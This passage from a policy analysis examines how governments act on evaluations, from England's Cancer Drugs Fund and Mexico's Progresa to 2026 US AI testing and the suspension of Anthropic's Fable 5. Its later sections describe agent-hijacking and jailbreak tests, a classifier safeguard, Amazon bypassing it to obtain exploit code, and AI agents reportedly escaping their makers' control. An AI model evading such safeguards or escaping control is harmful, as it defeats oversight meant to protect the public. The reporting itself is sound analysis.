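The Troubled Families evaluation arrived after the decision, but ministers often had the evaluation of a cancer drug first and paid for the drug anyway. Before the 2010 election, the Conservatives promised a fund to give patients in England the cancer drugs their doctors recommended. NICE's approval normally obliges the health service to pay for a drug, and the promise appealed to people who had read about patients being refused drugs that NICE had judged too expensive for their benefit.

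The fund opened later that year and paid for drugs that NICE had rejected, had not finished appraising or had never appraised. The Science Media Centre's *The Cancer Drugs Fund* puts the fund's initial budget at £50 million a year and its total cost at £1.27 billion by March 2016, when the original fund closed. In 2014–15 the fund spent £416 million against a budget of £280 million.

Spending £1.27 billion at £30,000 per QALY, the top of NICE's old threshold range, should produce at least 42,000 years of life in perfect health or the equivalent. Nobody knows how many the fund produced, because the government did not set it up to collect the necessary patient data. A researcher behind the main later study said in Cancer World's *Cancer drugs* that the politicians responsible should explain why they had not rigorously reviewed what was happening.

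*Do patient access schemes for high-cost cancer drugs deliver value to society?* (Aggarwal, Fojo and colleagues, 2017) examined the 29 drugs that the Cancer Drugs Fund covered in January 2015, for 47 specific uses, or indications. Its criteria included trial results, evidence from ordinary patients, cost-effectiveness and the scales that the American and European cancer societies use to judge clinical benefit, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Cancer drugs fund did not provide meaningful value to patients, say researchers*.

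King's College London's *Cancer Drugs Fund 'failed to deliver meaningful value to patients and society'* (2017) reports that only 18 of the 47 indications (38%) had a trial showing that the drug helped patients live longer. The median gain among those 18 was about three months. NICE had already rejected 26 of the 47 on cost-effectiveness grounds. The researchers warned that some patients may have suffered side effects for no benefit.

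Four drugs accounted for most applications to the fund and for 18 indications. In January 2015 the fund removed 13 of these indications because the evidence of benefit was insufficient. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that the evidence had not changed since the fund approved them. The fund was running out of money, and this led it to judge inadequate the same trials it had accepted for approval.

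The study's assessment of the fund is based on trial results rather than on outcomes among the patients it treated. A trial may also miss a survival benefit because it was too short or because control patients later received the drug. Delyth Morgan, who ran the charity Breast Cancer Now, told the BBC that many patients were alive because of the fund, although she also called it a sticking plaster. That may well be true of some of them, but her claim, like the count of families turned around, lacks a comparison group.

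Ministers could defend the fund in principle, since an elected government may decide that cancer deserves more than NICE's threshold allows, and the fund did this openly, with its own budget. The defence was weaker in practice, because Aggarwal and colleagues found no evidence that justified favouring cancer drugs over surgery, radiotherapy or medicines for other diseases. Most people with other illnesses would never have learned what the health service could have bought for them with the same money.

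Steps 1 to 4 held for the drugs that NICE had appraised. The fund then let ministers avoid the consequence at step 5 without changing the appraisal. Almost nothing happened at step 6 until the cost became hard to sustain.

The 2016 reform brought NICE back into decisions about the Cancer Drugs Fund. NICE now appraises new cancer drugs first and can recommend or reject them. If a drug might prove cost-effective but the evidence is still too uncertain, NICE can place it in the fund for a limited time while researchers collect more data. Richard Sullivan, who led the study, accepted that the new fund would no longer pay for drugs NICE had rejected. He still objected, in the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's *England's Cancer Drugs Fund 'failed to deliver meaningful value to patients'*, that cancer drugs had an arrangement other treatments lacked.

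### Cannabis and the dismissal of David Nutt

The UK home secretary must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before changing a drug's legal class, but need not follow its advice. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 created the council and sorts illegal drugs into Classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. The council's members include scientists, doctors and people with experience of policing and treatment. They review existing research and do not normally run their own trials.

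In January 2004 the UK government moved cannabis from Class B to Class C, as the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs had advised, and the maximum sentence for possession fell from five years to two. Press reports about stronger varieties and mental illness followed. The council reviewed the evidence again in 2005 and recommended no change, which the government accepted. Gordon Brown became prime minister in June 2007 and announced another review within weeks. Before the council reported, he said publicly that the government needed to send young people a message that cannabis was unacceptable.

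The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs published its report on cannabis on 7 May 2008. It found that the drug could harm mental health but that any causal link with psychotic illness was probably weak. Most members wanted to keep it in Class C. The same day, the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, told Parliament that she would return cannabis to Class B. She argued that the long-term effects of the stronger varieties were uncertain and that the government should err on the side of caution. She also cited public perception and the needs of the police. The change took effect in January 2009.

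A cautious minister can reasonably act on a small chance of serious harm, as in the worked example. But Smith's argument also depended on a higher class reducing cannabis use. Official surveys suggested that use had fallen while the drug was in Class C. This didn't prove that the lower class caused the fall, but it gave little support for expecting a higher class to reduce use.

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, became the council's chair later in 2008. In January 2009 he published an article comparing the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding, and Smith rebuked him for it. The council then recommended moving ecstasy from Class A to Class B, but the government refused. In a lecture that July, Nutt argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and criticised the reasoning behind the cannabis decision. A pamphlet based on the lecture came out at the end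 of October, and Alan Johnson, Smith's successor, asked him to resign on 30 October.

Johnson argued in his defence that Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Nutt replied that he had been speaking as a scientist. Both had a point, because the lecture combined a comparison of harms, which was well within Nutt's expertise, with criticism of how ministers had weighed them. Five other council members resigned within a fortnight.

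Steps 1 to 4 had been followed in 2008, except that Brown announced his own view early. The government commissioned the review, the council completed it, the report came out, and Smith gave reasons for rejecting its main recommendation. She broke no rule at step 5. The dismissal punished an adviser for what he said after the decision, but it could also affect the next evaluation, because advisers who fear for their positions may soften what they report at step 3.

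The government responded in March 2010 by publishing general principles for scientific advice. Under these, ministers should not prejudge advice before it is published, as Brown had done, and should publicly explain any decision to reject it. Advisers keep their academic freedom but should make clear when they are not speaking for their committee. In 2011 the Home Office and the council agreed a working protocol for how the home secretary would request advice and reply to it. She could still reject the council's advice, but the council would first have a chance to discuss her reasons.

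### Progresa and two changes of government

The evaluation of Mexico's Progresa came much closer to being used as intended. President Ernesto Zedillo's government launched the programme in 1997. It paid mothers in poor rural households if their children attended school and the family went to health check-ups. Mexican presidents had tended to replace their predecessors' anti-poverty programmes with their own. Santiago Levy, the deputy finance minister who helped to design Progresa, wanted credible evidence partly so that the programme would survive Zedillo's departure.

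The government could not reach every poor village at once, which made a randomised evaluation easier to defend. Of 506 villages in seven states, 320 entered the programme in 1998 and 186 had to wait. The villages that waited were chosen at random, so the researchers, unlike the Troubled Families evaluators, did not have to rely on matching. The International Food Policy Research Institute in Washington led the analysis, which gave the results some independence from the ministry that ran the programme.

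The programme affected schooling most among children who had just finished primary school, raising their enrolment from 58% to 69%, according to the economist Paul Schultz. Another economist, Paul Gertler, found less illness among young children. The waiting villages joined around the end of 1999, before the presidential election of July 2000, so the trial could compare villages with and without the programme for less than two years. After that, researchers could only compare villages that had joined earlier with those that had joined later.

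Vicente Fox's election victory ended 71 years of rule by Zedillo's party. Fox had strong political reasons to drop a rival party's programme, but he kept it, extended it to the cities and renamed it Oportunidades in 2002. It grew from about 2.6 million households at the end of 1999 to 5 million in 2004.

The evaluation probably helped, because it gave Fox a reason to continue the programme that did not depend on trusting his opponents. But millions of families would also have lost money if he had closed it, and the Inter-American Development Bank lent $1 billion for its expansion. Levy also stayed in government under Fox, as head of the social security institute. Nobody can separate these influences with only one programme and one change of president.

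Fox might also have expected the payments to win votes. Villages had joined the programme in random order, and the political scientist Ana De La O found that those that joined earlier had higher turnout and gave more votes to Zedillo's party in 2000. Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera later reanalysed the data and found no reliable effect on votes. If they are right, the programme survived without an obvious electoral reward, which makes it somewhat more plausible that the evidence had an influence.

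Progresa lasted for another three presidential terms and became Prospera in 2014. Andrés Manuel López Obrador took office in December 2018, and his government abolished the programme in 2019. It introduced the Benito Juárez scholarships instead, which were not tied to health check-ups. The government said it wanted to pay people directly, without intermediaries who could take a share or demand political loyalty. Critics of the old programme also pointed out that Mexico's poverty rate had fallen little in two decades.

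The national poverty rate is a poor test of one programme, because it also depends on wages, prices and growth. Later research strengthened the case for Progresa. Susan Parker and Tom Vogl found that children who grew up with the programme got more schooling, and that the girls worked and earned more as adults.

The original trial compared conditional cash with no programme, so it could not show whether cash would have worked as well without the conditions, which López Obrador dropped. Alan de Brauw and John Hoddinott found indirect evidence that the school condition mattered. Some families had never received the forms used to monitor attendance, and their children were less likely to go on to secondary school. That was a reason to test a new design against the old one before replacing the programme nationwide. Fox had received new results on a programme he could still make his own, but by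 2019 Progresa had been running for more than twenty years under the parties López Obrador had campaigned against.

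## The US centre for testing AI models and the halt on its public reports

Most of the evaluations described so far eventually became public, though some too late to affect a decision. In June 2026, according to press reports, the Trump administration told CAISI, its centre for testing AI models, to stop publishing results.

### From safety institute to CAISI

The US Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that sets measurement standards and does not regulate companies. The institute therefore needed developers' consent to test their models before release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and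 its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published the results.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US testing centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its voluntary agreements and continued testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also had to assess foreign models and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI.

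CAISI is small and has lacked stable leadership. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. In April 2026, a new director lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), citing a Commerce spokesperson's statement to Reuters. The head of NIST has since also been acting director.

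### The reports on Chinese models

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, so politicians chose the question at step 1. In its first large report, published on 30 September 2025, CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models, with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), including public ones and others CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

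Two of the tests concerned security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email, and tries to divert it from its task. In jailbreaking, the user words a harmful request so as to get round the model's refusals. CAISI announced these main results:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
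| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Agent hijacking | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than the American frontier models |
| Jailbreaking | The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

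The hijacking result is probably the most useful to a company choosing a model, but a ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, which are very different risks. The jailbreaking result came from one common technique, so a more determined attacker might get the American models to comply with more than 8% of requests. It is also less relevant to serious attackers than it seems, because anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The cost comparison relied on a single American model.

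Lutnick presented the report as proof that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. This is close to what Boswell calls the substantiating use. The findings may still be accurate, and a hospital about to build an agent on DeepSeek had good reason to want them. CAISI published another evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026.

### The order of 2 June

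On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new testing agreements with developers. The web page about them later disappeared from the government's site, though the agreements may still have been in effect.

Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an order on AI security. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between a rejected draft from May and the version Trump signed (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. The signed order also adds the commerce secretary to the list of people to consult.

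Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up a new system of review. The Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency) were to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The departments were also to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it and help choose the trusted partners that would receive it early.

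The 30-day period ends with the release to those partners, so the public may have to wait longer. It is also a maximum, so a developer could offer the government two days, or none, without breaching the order.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but gave dangerous help with biology, whatever CAISI's own tests had found. The order also doesn't tie any decision to a bad result. It expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or permits, so in the worked example the minister would learn that a model had been flagged but have no power under this order to delay it. That month the government did use another power, export controls, against Anthropic.

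The order does not mention CAISI, and it lists Commerce, through the director of NIST, as only one of several parties to consult. There were sound reasons to put the NSA in charge of a cyber benchmark, since it knows far more about attacking and defending computer systems than a standards agency does, but that did not require CAISI to stop publishing.

### The reported halt

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep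 testing models and sharing its work inside government. They also said some officials thought the order gave a new group a job CAISI was already doing.

A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, but told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. In November, AP found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which supports the Journal's report. By then the pause had lasted five months, three of them after the government said it had finished the framework.

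Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected quickly. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued mainly that the reports helped the United States compete. CAISI had used them to compare Chinese models with American ones and to warn companies about security flaws in DeepSeek's models, and its open findings also helped American researchers and testing firms. The halt therefore removed evidence that the administration's own party found useful.

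Senator Budd knew only from press reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings, and cited the Journal's article in a footnote.

### The unpublished framework

The departments met their deadline. On 4 August, a White House official told Semafor that the framework had been ready by 1 August and that the White House would brief AI companies that day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Companies that missed the briefing might therefore have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read.

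Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records' value was "measured in weeks". New models were already going through the secret review, and Congress might have to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections that the government said one of the new programmes required. Sedley had made the same point about delayed research in Britain.

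The first records came quickly. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes 132 pages from the White House science office, nearly all of them greyed out. The pages did show that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. That September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter that Semafor reported.

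On 30 October Cairncross's office refused to release any of the records it had found for the narrowed request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal, which came despite an agreement in September between the administration and Protect Democracy. A small news site lists the records in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

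| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

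The government's explanation is fairly persuasive for the 28 messages. The government says the names come from developers' confidential customer lists, and a public list of organisations with early access to a powerful model would also show thieves where to look for it. The dates show that officials were already clearing partners for early access in June, five weeks before they finished the rules for doing so.

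The case for withholding the seven-page framework is harder to assess. The exemption for internal deliberation normally protects discussion before a decision, but this was apparently a finished document that officials had presented to companies. The national security claim might justify secrecy on its own if the pages contain test thresholds or methods. It less obviously justifies withholding every sentence, including any that explain how a developer applies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

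Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) goes further, claiming that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The published order does not support this, because it makes participation voluntary and rules out permits. A company might still feel unable to refuse a government that has other ways to hurt it. Outsiders can't tell how voluntary the scheme is without seeing the framework or evidence of what happened to a developer that declined.

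### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, while the framework remained secret, the White House announced an executive order and a public accord with the AI companies it was reviewing. The vice president praised the preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The companies agreed to use independent auditors to check whether their systems worked as intended, and to try to stop their tools from hacking into other systems (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). The commitments are voluntary, and Trump called this "self-policing".

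On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI and keep the United States ahead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of the four is from NIST. The force was to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Law Street Media's *Who Doesn't Like Stephen Miller?*, Trump replaced Wiles with Stephen Miller on 6 November, three days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress.

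CAISI's position also changed, though the accounts of how come from unnamed officials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information on 12 October, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. Each official's account favours their own office. If the second is right, White House officials were helping to run CAISI from about April, before the June order.

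On 8 November AP reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who knew of the discussions. This matters because an informal arrangement leaves no published rule on who may see, delay or change a finding at step 3. Supporters told AP that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. They may be right, since the centre had little influence to lose on a budget of $10 million, and an evaluator is not much use if nobody senior listens to it.

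The force's members met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as present and gives the dates they agreed:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will introduce internal controls |
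| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the controls will cover cyber and biological security, and that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. For the first time, anyone can check the accord against set dates. But each company hires its auditor, and its board reviews compliance. METR's confidentiality agreement with OpenAI had already shown the weakness of evaluation on a company's own terms. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked in AP's report what role government testing has if companies are also encouraged to choose their own evaluators.

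### Secrecy or publication

There are serious reasons to keep some results secret. A report that explains how testers broke a model's safeguards would help others do the same. A secret benchmark stays useful for longer because developers can't train their models on its questions. Developers may also share more with evaluators who won't publish it. The NSA can also compare a model with methods that real attackers use, which it could hardly do in an open report.

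However, most of these arguments apply to methods and details. The DeepSeek announcement gave failure rates without explaining how to hijack an agent. For flaws that a developer can fix, the standard compromise among security researchers is to tell the company first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. A finding that a model is very good at hacking is harder to handle this way because there is nothing to repair. But developers often publish such findings about their own models, so a government that confirmed one might reveal little.

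Secrecy harms some of the people the order was meant to help. The order directs the homeland security department to make AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain. A small bank has no laboratory in which to test a model, so it now has to rely on the seller's account or on private evaluators whose access the seller controls.

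The halt on public reports takes away one way for researchers to check their own methods, which matters more while those methods are poor. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told AP that older tests looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. If CAISI has found a better way to test agents, outside researchers can't use it or check it for errors.

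Congress could still see results that are withheld from the public, because committees can receive classified briefings. Such briefings would address part of Budd's complaint but would not help the bank. The most defensible policy would probably be to publish a short conclusion for each model, stating the version tested, the evaluators' access and the uncertainty, and to classify the method where necessary. The reported instruction was much more restrictive than this.

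### What is known about the motive

AP reported that critics worried the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, but the evidence does not yet support a claim that specific.

| Possible reason for the halt | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| To keep dangerous details from attackers | Concerns about Mythos and similar models, as summarised by Gizmodo | The pause covered CAISI's public reports as a whole |
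| To move control from Commerce to the White House and the security agencies | The text of the order; unnamed officials quoted by Reuters and AP | The NSA's expertise explains part of the change |
| To protect American developers from bad results | Critics' fears; the administration's stated dislike of burdensome regulation | OpenAI had asked for a stronger CAISI; the halt also cost the administration its reports on Chinese models |

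A struggle over control is the best-supported explanation for the halt, because the published order shows the change in authority, so the evidence doesn't depend on unnamed sources. The halt also ended the reports on Chinese models. This counts against the explanation that the government only wanted good publicity, since it could have kept those reports and stopped the rest. OpenAI's support for the centre is weaker evidence, because a company can welcome government testing and still prefer that the results stay private.

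The clearest sign of industry influence is that the review period fell from 90 days to 30 after some industry officials had asked for 14. This isn't proof of influence, because government officials may have decided for themselves that 90 days was too long when a rival's model might be out in two months.

No public document or named official links the midterm elections to either the halt or the refusal to release the framework. Cairncross's office did refuse four days before the vote, when the public was anxious about AI agents that had escaped their makers' control, but the lawsuit's timetable may explain that date.

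### GAO's chatbot tests

Congress has its own evaluator, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which the White House cannot direct. The head of GAO serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her, whereas a CAISI director lost the job within days. In November 2026, while CAISI's public reports were still halted, GAO published the results of its tests of AI chatbots. The developers replied that GAO had tested older models.

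The reply is fair because a newer model may have better safeguards or more dangerous capabilities. An auditor without pre-deployment access will also nearly always be behind, because it has to wait for a product's public release, test it, and then write and check a report, while developers replace their models every few months. GAO's work therefore cannot replace CAISI's when a government has to decide about a model before its release.

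Because the results were published, the developers could point to a specific weakness in the tests, and Congress or a newspaper can now ask them for results on the newer models. Since June, nobody outside the government and the companies has been able to raise that objection to CAISI's work, because they don't know which models it has tested.

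## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

In the month that CAISI's public reports stopped, the Trump administration acted on a test finding within about a day, forcing Anthropic to withdraw two AI models, one of which was on general release. The speed was unusual, given that many of the evaluations described so far reached decision-makers too late or changed nothing. The finding came from a company rather than a public evaluator, and officials published neither the evidence nor the standard they applied to it.

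### Testing before the release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. It therefore gave Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software.

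Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations, and when one detected a risky request, such as one about hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless. In its launch post, Anthropic said the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

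According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden tasks at once. But Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post that AISI had made progress towards one in a short initial test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives more detail from the model's technical documentation. AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days.

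A public evaluator had therefore made progress against the safeguards, and Anthropic had disclosed it, before officials heard from Amazon. The government let the release go ahead. Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and they did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

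### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 after its release. Its researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites sources familiar with Amazon who say that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. However, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a source quoted by Politico said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

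| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the finding |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 |
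| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, but he did not set out the evidence.

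US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. The order therefore covered foreign customers living in the country and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

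### Reckless company or narrow weakness

Officials blamed the suspension on Anthropic's response to the flaw as well as on the flaw itself. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

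Anthropic's side disputes nearly all of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only demanded that Anthropic take Fable 5 down. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix anything. On the day of the order, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

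The two sides also disagree about how serious the weakness was. According to Fox Business, the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. By contrast, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities when given the tasks in Amazon's report. It also reports that all eight models the company tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5.

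This is a sensible test, because a jailbreak that yields only what a weaker public model already offers gives an attacker very little. But Anthropic ran the test on its own product and covered only the examples in Amazon's report. If the technique had worked on much harder targets, weaker models' success on the easy ones would not show that it gave attackers little. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the research. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

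An independent evaluator could have settled much of this by trying the technique on harder targets. Neither side's account describes CAISI, AISI or any other public body reproducing Amazon's result before the order, and there was barely a day to do it. Semafor, cited by Nolan, reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, which may explain the haste. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with the company.

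Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), asks him to explain the technical evaluations behind the order and say who took part in them. It also asks whether his department had judged other models by the same standard and what criteria it would use to restore access.

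### CAISI's verdict and the settlement

Mythos 5 came back first. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the risk of diversion and that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says these partners were more than 100 institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says it remained unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

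For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The only public source for this verdict is Anthropic, which benefits from it. Anthropic doesn't say how long CAISI tested the safeguards, how hard it tried to break them, or how often it succeeded.

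Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, came closest to an official confirmation. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes his post on X, which said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The quoted text does not mention CAISI or any test result. The word "approve" also fits poorly with an executive order that rules out mandatory permits.

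If CAISI found the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, its testing gives the original order little support. The finding and the order are still compatible, because a safeguard can resist almost every attack and have one serious flaw. Only a fuller report could show whether Amazon had found such a flaw.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to three general conditions, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists from a letter seen by Reuters:

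- to look for security risks proactively and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Anthropic published more specific commitments, some of which continued earlier work:

- to give government evaluators early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and help from Anthropic's staff
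- to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to let it test the new safeguards
- to provide research teams and computing power for joint work
- to help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Early access to the safeguards is probably the most useful of these, because it lets a public evaluator look for flaws before a company's rivals, partners or customers do. However, neither list requires CAISI to publish what it finds. Lutnick can also reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its promises, and he can decide whether it has, because the conditions use vague words such as "proactively".

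Officials had reportedly demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, but the published terms don't include this demand. Many security experts told Herrera and Nolan that no known method can produce such guardrails. Anthropic also had strong commercial reasons to settle. It was preparing to list its shares, and Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of the government switching off its models at any time threatened those plans. Its agreement is therefore weak evidence that it thought the terms were fair.

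### The cost in blocked requests

The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not given a figure for the increase.

Suppose, for illustration, that the share of sessions in which a classifier intervened rose from 4% to 6%. In a million sessions, 20,000 more would switch to the weaker model at some point. If 100 of these came from real attackers, the change would interrupt about 200 harmless sessions for each attacker it stopped. This could still be worthwhile, because a harmless user would only get a somewhat worse answer, while a successful attack could do serious damage. But nobody outside Anthropic and the government has the numbers to judge whether it was worthwhile.

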